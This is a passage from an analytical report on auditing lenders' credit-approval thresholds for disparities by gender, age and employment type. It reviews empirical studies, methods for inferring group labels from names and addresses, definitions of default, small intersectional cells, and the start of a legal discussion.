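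The proposed measure, the gap in true-positive rates, also responds to differences in risk. The hypothetical lender described earlier knew every applicant's repayment probability exactly and required 80% from both groups. It approved 730 of the 850 applicants in group A who would have repaid (86%), but only 530 of the 770 in group B (69%). Its predictions were as good as they could be for both groups. The 17-point gap arose only because more of B's applicants were below the threshold, which is another form of inframarginality. A regulator who treated every such gap as a failure of accuracy would blame this lender for a difference in risk between its applicants.

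The measure can also understate a real difference in accuracy. In the example with the two signals, 800 applicants in each group would repay a loan, and the lender approves 57.5% of them in group A and 53.8% in group B. That gap of under four points seems small next to refusal rates of 10% and 30% among the better risks, because the measure also counts the many weaker risks who would have repaid. Among applicants who would default, the lender approves 20% in group A and 35% in group B, so an auditor can see the difference in accuracy more clearly by looking at both rates.

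Both rates depend on how refused applicants would have behaved, and Caro and colleagues think this must be estimated before regulators can use their measure. Approving a random sample of applicants just below the cut-off may not be enough, because a poor signal may give some lower-risk applicants scores far below the cut-off.

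## What have studies found for gender, age and employment type?

Few published studies of gender, age or employment type estimate approval thresholds. Most compare approval rates, error rates or prices, which give only indirect evidence about thresholds. There is a fair amount of evidence on gender, less on age and very little on employment type.

### Gender gaps in scoring models

Hurlin and colleagues offer a formal test for an auditor who has a scoring model and a set of borrowers with known outcomes. Unlike the four-fifths rule, the test accounts for how large a gap chance alone could produce. The auditor first picks a definition of fairness. Statistical parity compares women's and men's approval rates, and conditional statistical parity does so within classes of similar applicants. Equal odds compares women's and men's approval rates separately among people who repaid and people who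 defaulted. Sufficiency compares the repayment rates of women and men with similar scores.

The calculation is the same for every definition. For each class $k$ of people, the auditor draws up a table of women and men by decision (or, for sufficiency, by repayment). If $n_{uvk}$ is the number of people in a cell of that table, and $e_{uvk}$ the number expected if gender made no difference, the test statistic is

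$$F = \sum_k \sum_{u,v} \frac{(n_{uvk} - e_{uvk})^2}{e_{uvk}}.$$

A large $F$ means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, and the chi-squared distribution supplies the p-value.

Hurlin and colleagues applied the test to 1,000 German consumer loans, 310 of them to women. About 35% of the women and 28% of the men had defaulted. They trained six kinds of model on these loans, from logistic regression to a neural network. When gender was an input, the models failed most of the tests at the 5% level. Without it, most models passed, but the neural network still approved women and men at significantly different rates.

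Small choices in training could also change the result. One decision tree passed, but a second, tuned over a slightly different range of settings, failed nearly every test. To see how common this was, the team trained 891 trees and found 33 (3.7%) that were reasonably accurate and failed on statistical parity. The test wrongly fails 5% of fair models, so this count is weak evidence that the settings matter. However, the count leaves out any failing trees whose accuracy fell outside the team's chosen range.

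Like the adverse impact ratio, statistical parity can flag a model that doesn't hold women to a stricter standard. A model that approved exactly the people in the German data who repaid would approve 201 of the 310 women and 499 of the 690 men. If approval were unrelated to gender, the expected numbers would be 217 and 483. The model would fail the test, with an $F$ of 5.7 and a p-value of 0.017, even though it made no mistakes. Sufficiency is closer to a comparison of thresholds, because it concerns repayment at a given score. But the test adds up differences across all classes of score, while only borrowers near the cut-off reveal the effective threshold.

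The team repeated the exercise with 2005 data on 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, testing the models on clients not used for training. Only the neural network and XGBoost failed on statistical parity, and among clients who repaid, XGBoost also approved women and men at different rates. The results for both countries describe gaps in approval and error rates in models that researchers built from data on existing customers, and they don't show how any lender treated its applicants.

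Hurlin and colleagues also look for the input behind a failed test by giving everyone the same value for one input at a time and repeating the test. In the second German tree, treating all applicants as if they had no telephone raised the p-value for statistical parity from 0.02 to 0.52 and hardly reduced accuracy. The telephone variable was only weakly related to gender and to default, so an auditor who checked only for inputs correlated with gender could have missed it.

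### Loan officers and automatic approval

*Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?* (Arraiz, Bruhn and Ruiz-Ortega, 2026) compares automatic approval with loan officers' decisions at a bank in Peru. Small-business owners who applied for a loan in 2012 and 2013 answered questions on a tablet about their personality, skills and attitudes, and their answers produced a score. Those who scored above a cut-off automatically got an offer, with the size of the loan tied to the score. A loan officer reviewed everyone else. From a total of 1,883 applicants, the study compared women and men who scored close to the cut-off.

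Below the cut-off, officers made offers to about 80% of both women and men. Within six months, 48% of the men had taken out a new loan, but the share among women was 18 percentage points lower after controlling for age, sales and credit history. Women who borrowed got 61% less. Above the cut-off, the gaps in borrowing and loan size were not statistically significant. Arraiz and colleagues conclude that the officers offered women worse terms, and that automatic approval removed this bias.

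Their data support this only in part. Offers were equal above the cut-off because the rule gave everyone there an offer. The figures for new loans and loan size cover all supervised lenders in Peru, because many applicants used the bank's offer to borrow elsewhere. In the bank's own loan records, a much smaller set, the gap in loan size was in the same direction but not statistically significant. The result for new loans is based on only 279 applicants. There was also no such gap before the pilot, which Arraiz and colleagues attribute to the bank's officers having little experience with small firms.

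Two years after applying, women on both sides of the cut-off were less likely than men to have overdue debts. If women who only just qualified for automatic approval were better risks than men who only just qualified, the single cut-off held women to a higher effective threshold. Arraiz and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and the evidence for it is indirect because the overdue debts could be with any lender. The cut-off also didn't decide who received credit, since most people who missed it still got an offer from an officer.

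The clearest evidence of a double standard comes from an experiment on human decisions in Egypt. Jung (2025), in *Generous to Men or Harsh to Women?*, showed 720 microfinance loan officers past applications with randomly assigned names and paid them according to how well they predicted repayment. The same application was 6.2% more likely to be approved under a male name. The gap was 14.7% for loans that had later defaulted and 1.2% for loans that had been repaid. A lower threshold for men would produce this pattern, because it lets in men who are worse risks than those already approved. Since only the name differs, the experiment measures the approval gap at equal risk, but it doesn't estimate the thresholds.

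Jung then gave some officers advice from a chatbot built on GPT-4o. When the chatbot recommended approving a loan that had defaulted, officers who could discuss the case with it followed the advice more often if the applicant had a male name. Officers who saw the recommendation but couldn't ask questions showed no such difference. A lender whose software treats women and men alike can therefore still apply a double standard if staff make the final decision, and an audit of the software alone would not detect it.

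### Equal prices for unequal risks

*Gender as a Risk Factor* (2025) examines whether a Lithuanian peer-to-peer lending platform charges women and men according to their risk. In the full set of 10,893 loans, men defaulted about 1.7 times as often as women. The men were on average more than five years younger, but men defaulted more in almost every age group. In a regression on 9,707 loans that controlled for the platform's credit rating, age, loan amount and education, men's odds of default were 37% higher than women's. For example, if 7% of women with a certain profile default, about 9.3% of similar men do.

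In the Lithuanian study, interest rates did not differ significantly between women and men. The study concludes that women subsidise men, because a price that ignores gender averages over groups with different risks. This resembles the result for the large US platform, where loans to women were more profitable, but the Lithuanian study doesn't calculate profits, so the size of any subsidy is unknown. It also has no data on refused applicants and, like the US audit, doesn't estimate repayment at a cut-off.

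### How well can a model recover gender?

Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, trained models to predict a client's gender from the other inputs in the same Taiwanese credit card data. The best model had an area under the curve of 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Age and marital status were the most useful inputs, but credit limits and recent bills also carried some information. Meanwhile, the credit models came close to the ideal on standard fairness measures such as the adverse impact ratio.

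The ability to recover gender from other inputs doesn't show that a lender holds women to a stricter standard, though Navya and colleagues take it as proof of hidden discrimination. It can even make the standards more equal. In the earlier example, 84% of the women and 79% of the men with the same inputs would repay. If there were equal numbers of each, a model that couldn't tell them apart would score everyone at 0.815, which is 2.5 points too low for women. If another input identified gender correctly 65% of the time, the average error for women would fall to about 2.3 points. If the inputs revealed gender completely, the error would disappear and one cut-off would mean the same standard for both. Women's scores would rise and men's would fall, so the gap in approval rates might widen.

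### Why the findings on gender differ

These studies measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. For example, a lender can charge women and men the same prices and still earn more from women.

The women in the German data were younger than the men, had been in their jobs for less time and were less likely to own a home. In Lithuania, the women were older than the men. A comparison of default rates by gender partly reflects such differences, which vary by country and product. *Gender as a Risk Factor* also cites research on a Chinese platform that found no effect of gender on default.

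The choice of model can reverse the direction of a gap. Stancu (2025), in *Hidden Bias?*, trained four models on about 4.2 million observations of Romanian mortgages from 2017 to 2023, taken from the central bank's credit register. The gap between women and men in the share predicted to be good risks was 10.4 percentage points with logistic regression and 6.1 with a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. The random forest seemed to overestimate men's risk, while the other models were less favourable to women. A support vector machine showed almost no gap on this measure, but it was barely better than chance at separating good risks from bad.

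Stancu considers the random forest the fairest of the usable models. Its area under the curve was 0.98, which is implausibly high for a model that scores applicants. The inputs included whether the bank had since restructured the loan, with separate categories for loans already in trouble. No lender has this information when someone applies. The results therefore apply to monitoring existing mortgages and provide little evidence about approval.

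### Age and American mortgages

The largest study of refusals by age, *The Age Gap in Mortgage Access* (Amornsiripanitch, 2023), covers about 5 million applications to refinance a US mortgage between 2018 and 2020. Lenders refused 17.5% of them. After controlling for credit score, income, debt, property value and many other characteristics, the study found higher refusal rates for older applicants than for those aged 18 to 24. The difference was 2.4 percentage points for applicants in their fifties, 3.5 points for those in their sixties and 5.5 points for those aged 70 or over. The gap between Black and white applicants in the same data was 2.6 points.

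Among mortgages sold to Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys them from lenders, borrowers aged 70 or over also paid more interest than those in their thirties. The difference was about 0.1 percentage points when buying a home and 0.04 points when refinancing. Lenders pay Fannie Mae a fee based on a published table of risks, so in principle the rates they charge shouldn't depend on any other difference in risk. A later version of *The Age Gap in Mortgage Access* uses survey data to argue that older borrowers pay more partly because they compare fewer offers.

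These findings are gaps in approval and price, not thresholds. The data contain no repayment records, so older applicants' higher chance of refusal could reflect a stricter standard or a risk that the controls miss. Amornsiripanitch suspects that older people who still want to refinance may be in financial trouble, because most people prefer not to carry debt into retirement. Applicants under 25 are probably unusually good risks for their age, since few people that young own a home.

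The regressions control for whether any automated underwriting system recommended approval, which is a problem for an audit of automated lending. These systems approved older applicants less often. If the software applies a stricter standard to older applicants, controlling for its recommendation removes part of that effect, which is included-variable bias. The remaining gap then mostly reflects what lenders do beyond following the software.

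Lenders most often attributed the additional refusals of older applicants to insufficient collateral, which accounted for between 50% and 70% of the age gap. In these cases the home was worth too little relative to the loan, perhaps because the owner couldn't maintain it. Collateral matters to a lender mainly because it reduces the loss from a default, so two applicants who are equally likely to repay can get different decisions because one has a less valuable home.

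### Why age is hard to interpret

The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College's *Older Homeowners Are More Likely to Be Denied a Mortgage* explains that a borrower's death can lead to early repayment, which costs the lender interest, or to foreclosure. This risk has little to do with how reliably the borrower pays. A borrower with a 2% chance of dying each year has a 4% chance of dying during a two-year loan but a 26% chance during a 15-year mortgage. Amornsiripanitch found that refusals rise faster at the oldest ages, and more slowly for women, who tend to live longer. In the later version of the paper, tests using the COVID-19 pandemic also suggest that mortality explains part of the age gap.

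An auditor who counts early repayment after a death as a success will miss this cost. The lender may then appear to require a higher repayment probability from older applicants, when it requires the same expected profit from everyone. Retirement causes a similar problem for long loans, because a 60-year-old's salary may end well before the mortgage does. US rules let a lender consider how long an applicant has until retirement when judging whether their income will last.

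Neither explanation works for small, short loans. Yet the high-cost UK lender, whose first loans averaged less than six months, held older applicants to a stricter standard when measured by profit, though not clearly when measured by repayment. Of these studies, the one of this lender comes closest to estimating refusal by age while taking repayment into account, but loan officers made the decisions.

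Differences in credit history complicate comparisons between younger and older applicants. Amornsiripanitch cites American Express figures in which the average FICO score rises from 662 for people in their twenties to 749 for people over 59. A score of 749 is therefore about average for a 65-year-old but well above average for a 25-year-old. Only repayment data can show whether two such applicants with the same score are equally likely to repay.

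Young people's short histories might also make their risk harder to judge. Yang and Vasistha (2026), in *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction*, offer a partial check using 307,511 applications in a public dataset from the lender Home Credit. Their model's area under the curve was 0.719 for both the youngest and oldest age groups and 0.733 for the middle group, so it ranked young applicants about as well as old ones. But it flagged the youngest group as likely defaulters much more often. The model is a research exercise, and the results don't include a threshold for any group.

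The direction of the age effect varies between studies. In Stancu's logistic regression, each additional year of age raises the odds that a mortgage goes bad by about 3%, while research cited in *Gender as a Risk Factor* generally finds that older borrowers are safer. An auditor therefore can't reliably use the age gap in approval thresholds at one lender to predict the gap at a lender with a different product.

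### Employment type

None of these studies compares approval standards for employees with those for self-employed, temporary, part-time, informal or platform workers. Stancu's data record occupational status, but 94% of the borrowers were employees, and the regression reports a single coefficient for a variable with 14 categories, so it can't be used to compare the self-employed with anyone else. At the German bank that Bücker studied, self-employment predicted worse repayment among accepted borrowers, but this relationship became uncertain after adjusting for how the bank had selected them.

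*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) comes closest to addressing informal work. Credit scoring developed around applicants with payslips, bank statements and credit files, which many people in sub-Saharan Africa lack. In the survey data the paper uses, from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, job type was the third strongest predictor, after education and access to a mobile phone. For a group with little schooling, limited phone access and few formal jobs, a standard scorecard had an area under the curve of 0.78, compared with 0.85 for everyone. A model with a machine-learning component reached 0.84 for the same group.

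However, these models predict whether a person has a bank account, not whether they would repay a loan. Kanziga and colleagues chose this outcome because no public African data on loan defaults include enough protected characteristics. The figures for the group are also imprecise, since only about 37 of its 1,559 members had an account. The results make it plausible that standard data are less informative about people without formal jobs, but don't show whether lenders wrongly refuse them loans.

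Irregular income can make a loan riskier. Suppose an employee earns €3,000 every month, while a freelancer earns €2,000 in half the months and €4,000 in the rest. Each needs €2,600 a month for living costs and the loan. The freelancer will miss payments in the bad months without savings to cover them. A form that records only average income makes the two applicants look identical and doesn't show whether the freelancer has savings. Temporary workers' contracts may end before their loans do, while part-time workers may have a low but very steady income. A single category for everyone who isn't a full-time employee would mix these risks together.

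Under-documented income can miscalibrate a credit score and so create a threshold gap. A shopkeeper might earn €3,000 a month but be able to document only €2,200. A model that ignores employment type treats the shopkeeper like an employee who earns €2,200. If, at this documented income, 90% of shopkeepers repay but only 80% of employees do, the shared score is too low for shopkeepers, and the lender effectively holds them to a higher threshold. Adding employment type to the model, or using bank transactions to measure income, could correct this.

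As in the mortgage market, weak information can lead to refusals even when the lender uses the same threshold for every group. Suppose 1,000 delivery workers who find jobs through an app apply to a lender that requires an 85% chance of repayment. Half have a 95% chance of repaying and half have a 70% chance. If the lender can't tell them apart, it scores them all at 82.5% and refuses everyone, including the 500 with a 95% chance.

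A lender might automatically refuse applicants who can't upload a payslip, before scoring them. An auditor should count these refusals separately, because including them in a threshold test would make a documentation rule look like a judgement about risk. The rule could still affect the self-employed far more than employees.

A gap in thresholds by employment type can also produce a gap by gender or age. If a lender's effective threshold is 90% for the self-employed and 84% for employees, and 40% of the women but 10% of the men near the threshold are self-employed, the average threshold is 86.4% for women and 84.6% for men. This 1.8-point gap disappears when the auditor compares women and men with the same type of work. That comparison helps locate the cause, but it doesn't show that the stricter standard for the self-employed is justified. The same could happen with age if many of the self-employed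 applicants are older people who have left a permanent job.

### What is missing

There appears to be no published threshold test of an automated lender by gender, age and employment type together. The existing studies each lack something that such a test would need:

| Study | Whose decisions | Attributes | Includes refused applicants | Includes repayment | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
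| Hurlin and colleagues | Research models, Germany and Taiwan | Gender | No | Yes | Approval and error-rate gaps |
| Arraiz and colleagues | Officers and software, Peru | Gender | Yes | Yes, for debts to any lender | Gaps in offers, borrowing and loan size |
| Jung | Officers, Egypt | Gender | No | Yes | Approval gap at equal risk |
| *Gender as a Risk Factor* | Platform, Lithuania | Gender | No | Yes | Price gap and default gap |
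| Stancu | Research models, Romania | Gender | No | Yes | Approval and error-rate gaps |
| Amornsiripanitch | Mortgage lenders, US | Age | Yes | No | Approval and price gaps |
| Dobbie and colleagues | Officers, UK | Gender, age | Yes | Yes, for approved loans | Gap at the margin |

A suitable dataset would contain every application to one lender over several years, including incomplete ones, with the score, the cut-off and the model version in use. It would record each applicant's sex, date of birth, detailed employment type and how the lender verified their income. For approved applicants, it would also include the loan terms, whether they accepted the loan and how they repaid over a fixed period. The lender could test whether the estimates also hold just below the cut-off by approving a few applicants there at random.

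Dividing applicants by sex, two age bands and two employment types gives eight groups. By the earlier count of rates and unknowns, a threshold test would need only three regions or products if its assumptions about risk hold for all eight groups.

A shortage of loans is likely to be a bigger obstacle. Among all the Romanian mortgage borrowers, 94% were employees. If the share is the same near the cut-off, an auditor would need more than 8,000 loans in that narrow band to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap between employees and everyone else. For a group that makes up 1% of borrowers near the cut-off, as self-employed women over 60 might, the auditor would need about 47,000. Only a large lender, or several lenders that pool comparable records, could supply that many.

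## How do group labels and definitions of default change the estimate?

To compare repayment between groups, an auditor needs to know each borrower's group and whether they repaid. Lenders often don't record applicants' sex or race, so the auditor has to infer it. Lenders do record payments, but the auditor must decide what counts as a default. Either step can shrink a real gap between approval thresholds or create a false one.

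### Inferring sex and race from names

To estimate an applicant's sex, auditors usually start from first names. The CFPB's *Preventing illegal discrimination in auto lending* describes how lenders use a public Social Security database that counts people by first name. If 95 of every 100 people with a certain name are women, an applicant with that name has a 95% probability of being a woman.

Inferring gender from names works less well for some names. Kim, Andrea and Nicola are men's names in some countries and women's in others, as *A gender equality paradox in academic publishing* (2020) points out, and many Chinese names stop indicating gender when written in Latin letters. *The Legibility Gap* (2026) found that common tools recognise far fewer Eastern names than Western ones. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) cites a survey of almost 20,000 scholars in which tools misclassified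 women 3.5 times as often as men. Even the best tool misclassified 43% of Chinese women.

For race, American auditors combine surname and address in a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The CFPB takes its surnames from a census list of 162,253 names that covers about 90% of the population. For a person with surname $n$ who lives in area $z$, the probability of belonging to group $g$ is

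$$\Pr(g \mid n, z) = \frac{\Pr(g \mid n)\,\Pr(z \mid g)}{\sum_{g'} \Pr(g' \mid n)\,\Pr(z \mid g')}.$$

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and that 0.03% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of its white population live in the applicant's area. Including the area triples the odds that the applicant is Black, from 40:60 to 120:60, so the probability rises from 40% to 67%. This calculation is accurate only if surname and area are unrelated within each racial group, which isn't the case when relatives with the same surname live near each other.

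Age and employment type normally come from the application form. Age is rarely in doubt, but someone with a salaried job and a small business could choose either employment category.

### What labelling errors do to a gap

The simplest approach is to give everyone the likelier label. Let $v_w$ be the share of people labelled as women who are women, and $v_m$ the share of those labelled as men who are men. If the errors have nothing to do with repayment among people of the same sex, then

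$$\text{estimated gap} = (v_w + v_m - 1) \times \text{true gap}.$$

Suppose that 84% of women and 79% of men at the cut-off repay, and that the labels are correct for 90% of applicants labelled as women and 95% of those labelled as men. The auditor then finds repayment rates of 83.5% and 79.25%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 4.25 because each labelled group includes some members of the other.

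Errors that are related to the outcome can also widen a gap. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, found this risk in car insurance prices in North Carolina, where errors in inferred race varied with the racial mix and wealth of a neighbourhood. They also review earlier work on lending, in which two studies of mortgages found that inferred race exaggerated disparities and later studies found that it could understate them.

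A small example shows how both can happen. A lender receives equal numbers of applications from two neighbourhoods. In the first, 80% of applicants are Black and the lender approves 60% of all applicants. In the second, 20% are Black and it approves 80%. Everyone else is white, and the auditor knows only these shares. Three common calculations give three different gaps between white and Black approval rates:

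| Calculation | Estimated gap, points |
|---|---|
| Give every applicant the likelier race | 20 |
| Count an applicant with an 80% probability of being Black as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one | 12 |
| Regress approval on the probability of being Black | 33 |

If approval depends only on the neighbourhood, the true gap is 12 points and the weighted calculation is right. If it depends only on race, the true gap is 33 points and the regression is right. Labelling everyone overstates the gap in the first case and understates it in the second. The auditor cannot tell from the data which case applies, because the data are identical in both.

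### Bounds when nobody's group is known

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that this ambiguity is general. Unless the names or addresses perfectly predict either the group or the outcome, no amount of data determines the gap without further assumptions. They calculate the range of gaps that the data allow instead. If a share $b$ of a neighbourhood's applicants are Black and the lender approves a share $a$ of all its applicants, the share who are both Black and approved lies between

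$$\max(0,\; a + b - 1) \quad\text{and}\quad \min(a,\; b).$$

In the example, this puts the Black approval rate anywhere from 40% to 80% and the white rate from 60% to 100%. The approval gap could therefore be 60 points in favour of white applicants or 20 points in favour of Black applicants.

Kallus and colleagues tried the method on 14,903 American mortgage applications in which applicants had reported their own race. The data had no surnames, so they used county and income to predict race. Every range contained the true gap in approval rates, but the ranges were wide and all included zero.

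Good predictors of group membership, such as familiar first names used to infer sex, considerably narrow the range of possible approval gaps. Suppose 1,000 applicants have names that are 98% female, and the lender approves 540 of them. Another 1,000 have names that are 98% male, and it approves 720. The approval gap between men and women must lie between 14 and 22 points, so the auditor can be certain, sampling error aside, that the lender approves men at a higher rate.

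### Estimators tested against known race

Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, compared the usual calculations on 54,248 applications for home-purchase mortgages in the Los Angeles area in 2023. They knew each applicant's race but not their surname, so they simulated surnames by drawing at random from those common in each racial group. The true adverse impact ratio for Black applicants relative to white applicants was 86.9%. Labelling and weighting both gave ratios closer to 100%, mainly because they overestimated the approval rate for Black applicants.

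The weighted calculation was typically off by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the best alternative, a regression on the race probabilities. Part of that improvement came from better assumptions about who applies for mortgages. The weighted calculation started from the racial mix of the whole area, and the regression from a mix adjusted to the applicants' incomes.

The test favours the regression because the simulated surnames depend only on race, so they have no other link to approval. In a separate simulation, Fisher and colleagues let the neighbourhood affect approval directly. Once that effect reached about 30 points, the regression did worse than the simpler calculations.

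Pipal and colleagues found a similar pattern with real names. In a sample of 19,998 North Carolina voters who had stated their race, they estimated the gap in Democratic registration between white and Black voters. Labelling understated the gap by 36% to 65%, depending on the tool, and weighting by 58% to 81%. The estimate from BIRDiE, a method that also uses the outcome to update each person's race probabilities, differed from the true gap of 52.9 points by only 1.2 points.

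A tool can also bias the estimate by leaving some names unlabelled. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the language models in the test, labelled only half of the voters. Those it left out were disproportionately older Black voters, which contributed to a six-year error in the estimated age gap between white and Black voters. The true gap was 4.3 years. An auditor who drops applicants with unclear names could likewise mistake a change in the sample for a difference between groups.

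### When probabilities are enough

Kurbucz (2026), in *Identification of Latent Group Effects under Conditional Calibration*, works out when group probabilities alone determine a gap. In a threshold audit, let $p$ be the probability that a borrower is a woman, $Y$ whether she or he repaid, and $S$ the lender's score. With $\bar{p}(S)$ and $\bar{Y}(S)$ for the averages among borrowers with the same score, the gap between women and men is

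$$\tau = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(p - \bar{p}(S))(Y - \bar{Y}(S))\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(p - \bar{p}(S))^2\big]}.$$

If the auditor includes only borrowers at the cut-off, $\tau$ is the gap between the effective thresholds. Suppose half of these borrowers have names that give a 90% probability of being a woman, and 83.5% of this half repay. The other half have names that give a 10% probability, and 79.5% of them repay. The repayment rates differ by 4 points and the probabilities by 80, so the gap between women and men is $4/0.8 = 5$ points. Labelling each borrower with the more likely gender would have given a gap of 4 points.

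The result holds only if, among people with the same score, some names are more likely than others to belong to women. Otherwise the auditor has nothing to compare. Names must also not help predict repayment once sex and score are known. This second condition fails if, for example, certain women's names are common only among older people, who repay at a different rate.

Finally, the probabilities must be right for the people in the audit. If only a fifth of a lender's borrowers are women, a borrower whose name is 90% female in the general population has only a 69% chance of being a woman. Kurbucz suggests checking and correcting the probabilities on a sample of people whose group is known. He also bounds the effect of any remaining error. Provided the other conditions hold, probabilities that are wrong by up to 5 points can shift the estimate for the names in the example by at most an eighth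 of the true gap, and such errors can't create a gap where none exists.

### What counts as repayment

Even if every group label is correct, the estimate depends on the outcome the auditor chooses. Suppose a lender makes one-year loans of €1,000 to 100 women and 100 men at the cut-off. Each borrower who repays in full also pays €100 in interest. Ten women and ten men default, but the women default later, after repaying €700 on average, compared with €200 for the men.

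| Outcome | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Default in the first four months | 2% | 7% |
| Default during the whole loan | 10% | 10% |
| Share of the money lent that is lost | 3% | 8% |
| Profit per loan | €60 | €10 |

Both groups face the same 90% repayment threshold when default is measured over the whole loan. The lender holds women to a stricter standard when the measure is early default, losses or profit, because it could accept riskier women and still do as well as it does on men. It breaks even on women if 75% of them repay, but needs 89% of men to repay. A lender that aimed for equal profit would therefore set a lower repayment threshold for women, and an audit that measured only default would flag it for treating men more harshly.

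Early default can be measured within months, but it misses borrowers who get into trouble later, and at the high-cost UK lender it predicted long-run profit poorly. Default over the whole loan matches the usual meaning of repayment but ignores how much the lender recovers. Profit reflects both repayment and recoveries, but it also depends on the interest rate, so a group can look profitable because the lender overcharges it.

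Comparing default rates also requires giving every loan the same amount of time to default. Suppose 6% of borrowers, men and women alike, default in their first year and another 4% in their second. If all the loans to men are two years old but half of those to women are only one year old, the recorded default rates will be 10% for men and 8% for women. The auditor can avoid this false gap by counting defaults within the same number of months for every loan and leaving out loans newer than that.

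### Default is partly the lender's doing

Whether someone can repay a loan depends on its terms as well as on their income and habits. A loan of €6,000 over three years costs €194 a month at 10% interest and €223 a month at 20%. Over 18 months at 10%, it costs €360 a month. Someone with €210 to spare each month can afford only the three-year loan at 10%.

A lender that overestimates a group's risk and charges it more can cause some of the defaults it predicted. Suppose the lender charges 20% interest to women at the approval cut-off and 10% to men at the cut-off, and 84% of each group repay. The effective thresholds are equal. But if 88% of the women would have repaid at 10% interest, the lender requires a higher repayment rate from women than from men on the same terms.

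The 88% figure is hard to estimate because lenders charge more to people they already consider risky, so comparing women who paid different rates mixes the effect of the rate with the effect of risk. The auditor needs differences in rates that are unrelated to risk, such as those from a trial in which the lender sets rates at random. Without such differences, it is safer to report the threshold as the repayment rate on the terms the lender offered, and to show those terms for each group.

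How a lender treats borrowers after approval can change which loans are recorded as defaults. The FDIC's *Consumer Compliance Examination Manual* (2025), a US bank regulator's guide for its examiners, includes loan modifications, late charges and collection in a fair-lending checklist. Suppose 15 of 100 women and 15 of 100 men fall behind, and the lender reschedules five of the men's loans and none of the women's. If those five men recover and the other borrowers who fell behind default, the records show 15 defaults among women and 10 among men. Women then appear to be worse risks, and an audit could miss a stricter approval standard for them.

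### Twenty-four small groups

An audit by sex, age and employment type should also compare combinations of the three. Suppose the effective threshold is 90% for younger women and older men, and 80% for older women and younger men. If the four groups are equally large, the average threshold is 85% for women, men, younger applicants and older applicants, so separate audits by sex and by age would show no disparity.

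Two sexes, four age bands and three employment types give 24 cells, and some will be nearly empty. If 40% of the borrowers near the cut-off are women, 10% are over 60 and 6% are self-employed, and these traits are unrelated, only about 14 of 6,000 such borrowers are self-employed women over 60. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) leaves out any cell with fewer than 25 people. Even 25 is far too few for estimating approval thresholds, because a repayment rate of 90% among 25 people has a standard error of six percentage points.

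Testing many cells also produces false alarms. If no cell differs from the rest and the auditor runs 24 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{24} \approx 71\%.$$

Tests that share borrowers aren't independent, so the exact figure will differ. The auditor can simply divide the 5% by 24 and require a p-value below about 0.002 in each test. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to 5% or less, but the auditor needs about twice as many loans to detect a gap of the same size.

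The gap between the best and worst cells is particularly misleading. If all 24 cells have a true repayment rate of 90% and contain 100 loans each, chance alone will typically separate the highest and lowest observed rates by about 12 points. Tomar found similar instability in models that predict outcomes such as income and employment from US census surveys. When he reran the same audit with a different random seed, which also changed the sample, the worst-off combination of race and sex changed 58% of the time. He recommends publishing a baseline for this chance variation next to the result.

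Partial pooling makes better use of small cells. Like the threshold test's hierarchical priors, it pulls each cell's estimate towards the overall average, and small cells the most. For a cell with $n$ loans, the weight on its own repayment rate is

$$w = \frac{n}{n + \sigma^2/\omega^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of individual outcomes and $\omega$ is the standard deviation of the true rates across cells. If the average rate is 85% and $\omega$ is three points, a cell with 14 loans gets a weight of 9%. Should all 14 borrowers repay, the pooled estimate is 86.3% instead of 100%. A cell with 1,000 loans and a 90% repayment rate has a weight of 88%, and its estimate only falls to 89.4%.

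Pooling reduces false alarms, but it can hide a small group that faces a stricter standard. Pulling each cell's estimate towards a prediction from its sex, age band and employment type, instead of towards the overall average, helps with this. The estimate for self-employed women over 60 then uses data from other women, other older people and other self-employed borrowers. The auditor should still report how uncertain the estimate is, since 14 loans are too few to rule out a large gap.

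### People who never apply

All these estimates describe only people who applied. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men want a loan, and 600 of each would meet the lender's threshold. All the men apply, but 500 women, including 300 who would have qualified, don't apply because they expect a refusal. The lender approves 300 of the 500 women who apply and 600 of the 1,000 men. The approval rates and thresholds are equal, but women get half as many loans as men.

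The Los Angeles data show how much applicants can differ from the population. Hispanic applicants were as likely to get a mortgage as white ones, with an adverse impact ratio of 100.3%. But Hispanic people made up 45% of the area's population and only 17% of the applicants. After adjusting the population to match the applicants' incomes, the expected share is still 26%. Fear of refusal could explain some of the remaining difference, but so could savings, age or the choice of a government-backed mortgage, which the data exclude.

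The estimated threshold can also change when some people don't apply. Suppose that half the women who would score at the cut-off have a 90% chance of repaying, and half have a 70% chance. If all of them applied, 80% would repay. If half of the women with a 70% chance don't apply, the repayment rate among those who do is 83%. If men at the cut-off repay at a rate of 80%, the audit finds a three-point gap that comes from who applied.

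An auditor can't learn this from the lender's records, because they leave out people who didn't apply. The auditor would need to survey people who wanted credit, asking whether they applied and, if not, whether they expected a refusal. Records of people who checked their eligibility online or abandoned an application would also help, although they omit anyone who never contacted the lender.

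## When is a threshold gap unlawful, and may separate thresholds correct it?

Suppose an auditor estimates that a lender holds women to a 90% repayment threshold and men to 83%. Whether this is unlawful depends on how the gap arose, the kind of loan and where the lender operates. In the United States, it also depends on whether the main credit statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), forbids unintentional discrimination, which is still disputed.

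### What a gap contributes to a claim

A gap by itself is weak evidence of disparate treatment, because a miscalibrated score can produce one that nobody intended. An auditor finds direct evidence, such as a separate cut-off for women, by reading the software. A gap can still prompt an investigation. If most of it comes from one input, a lawyer will want to know why the lender chose that input and whether it applies it to everyone the same way.

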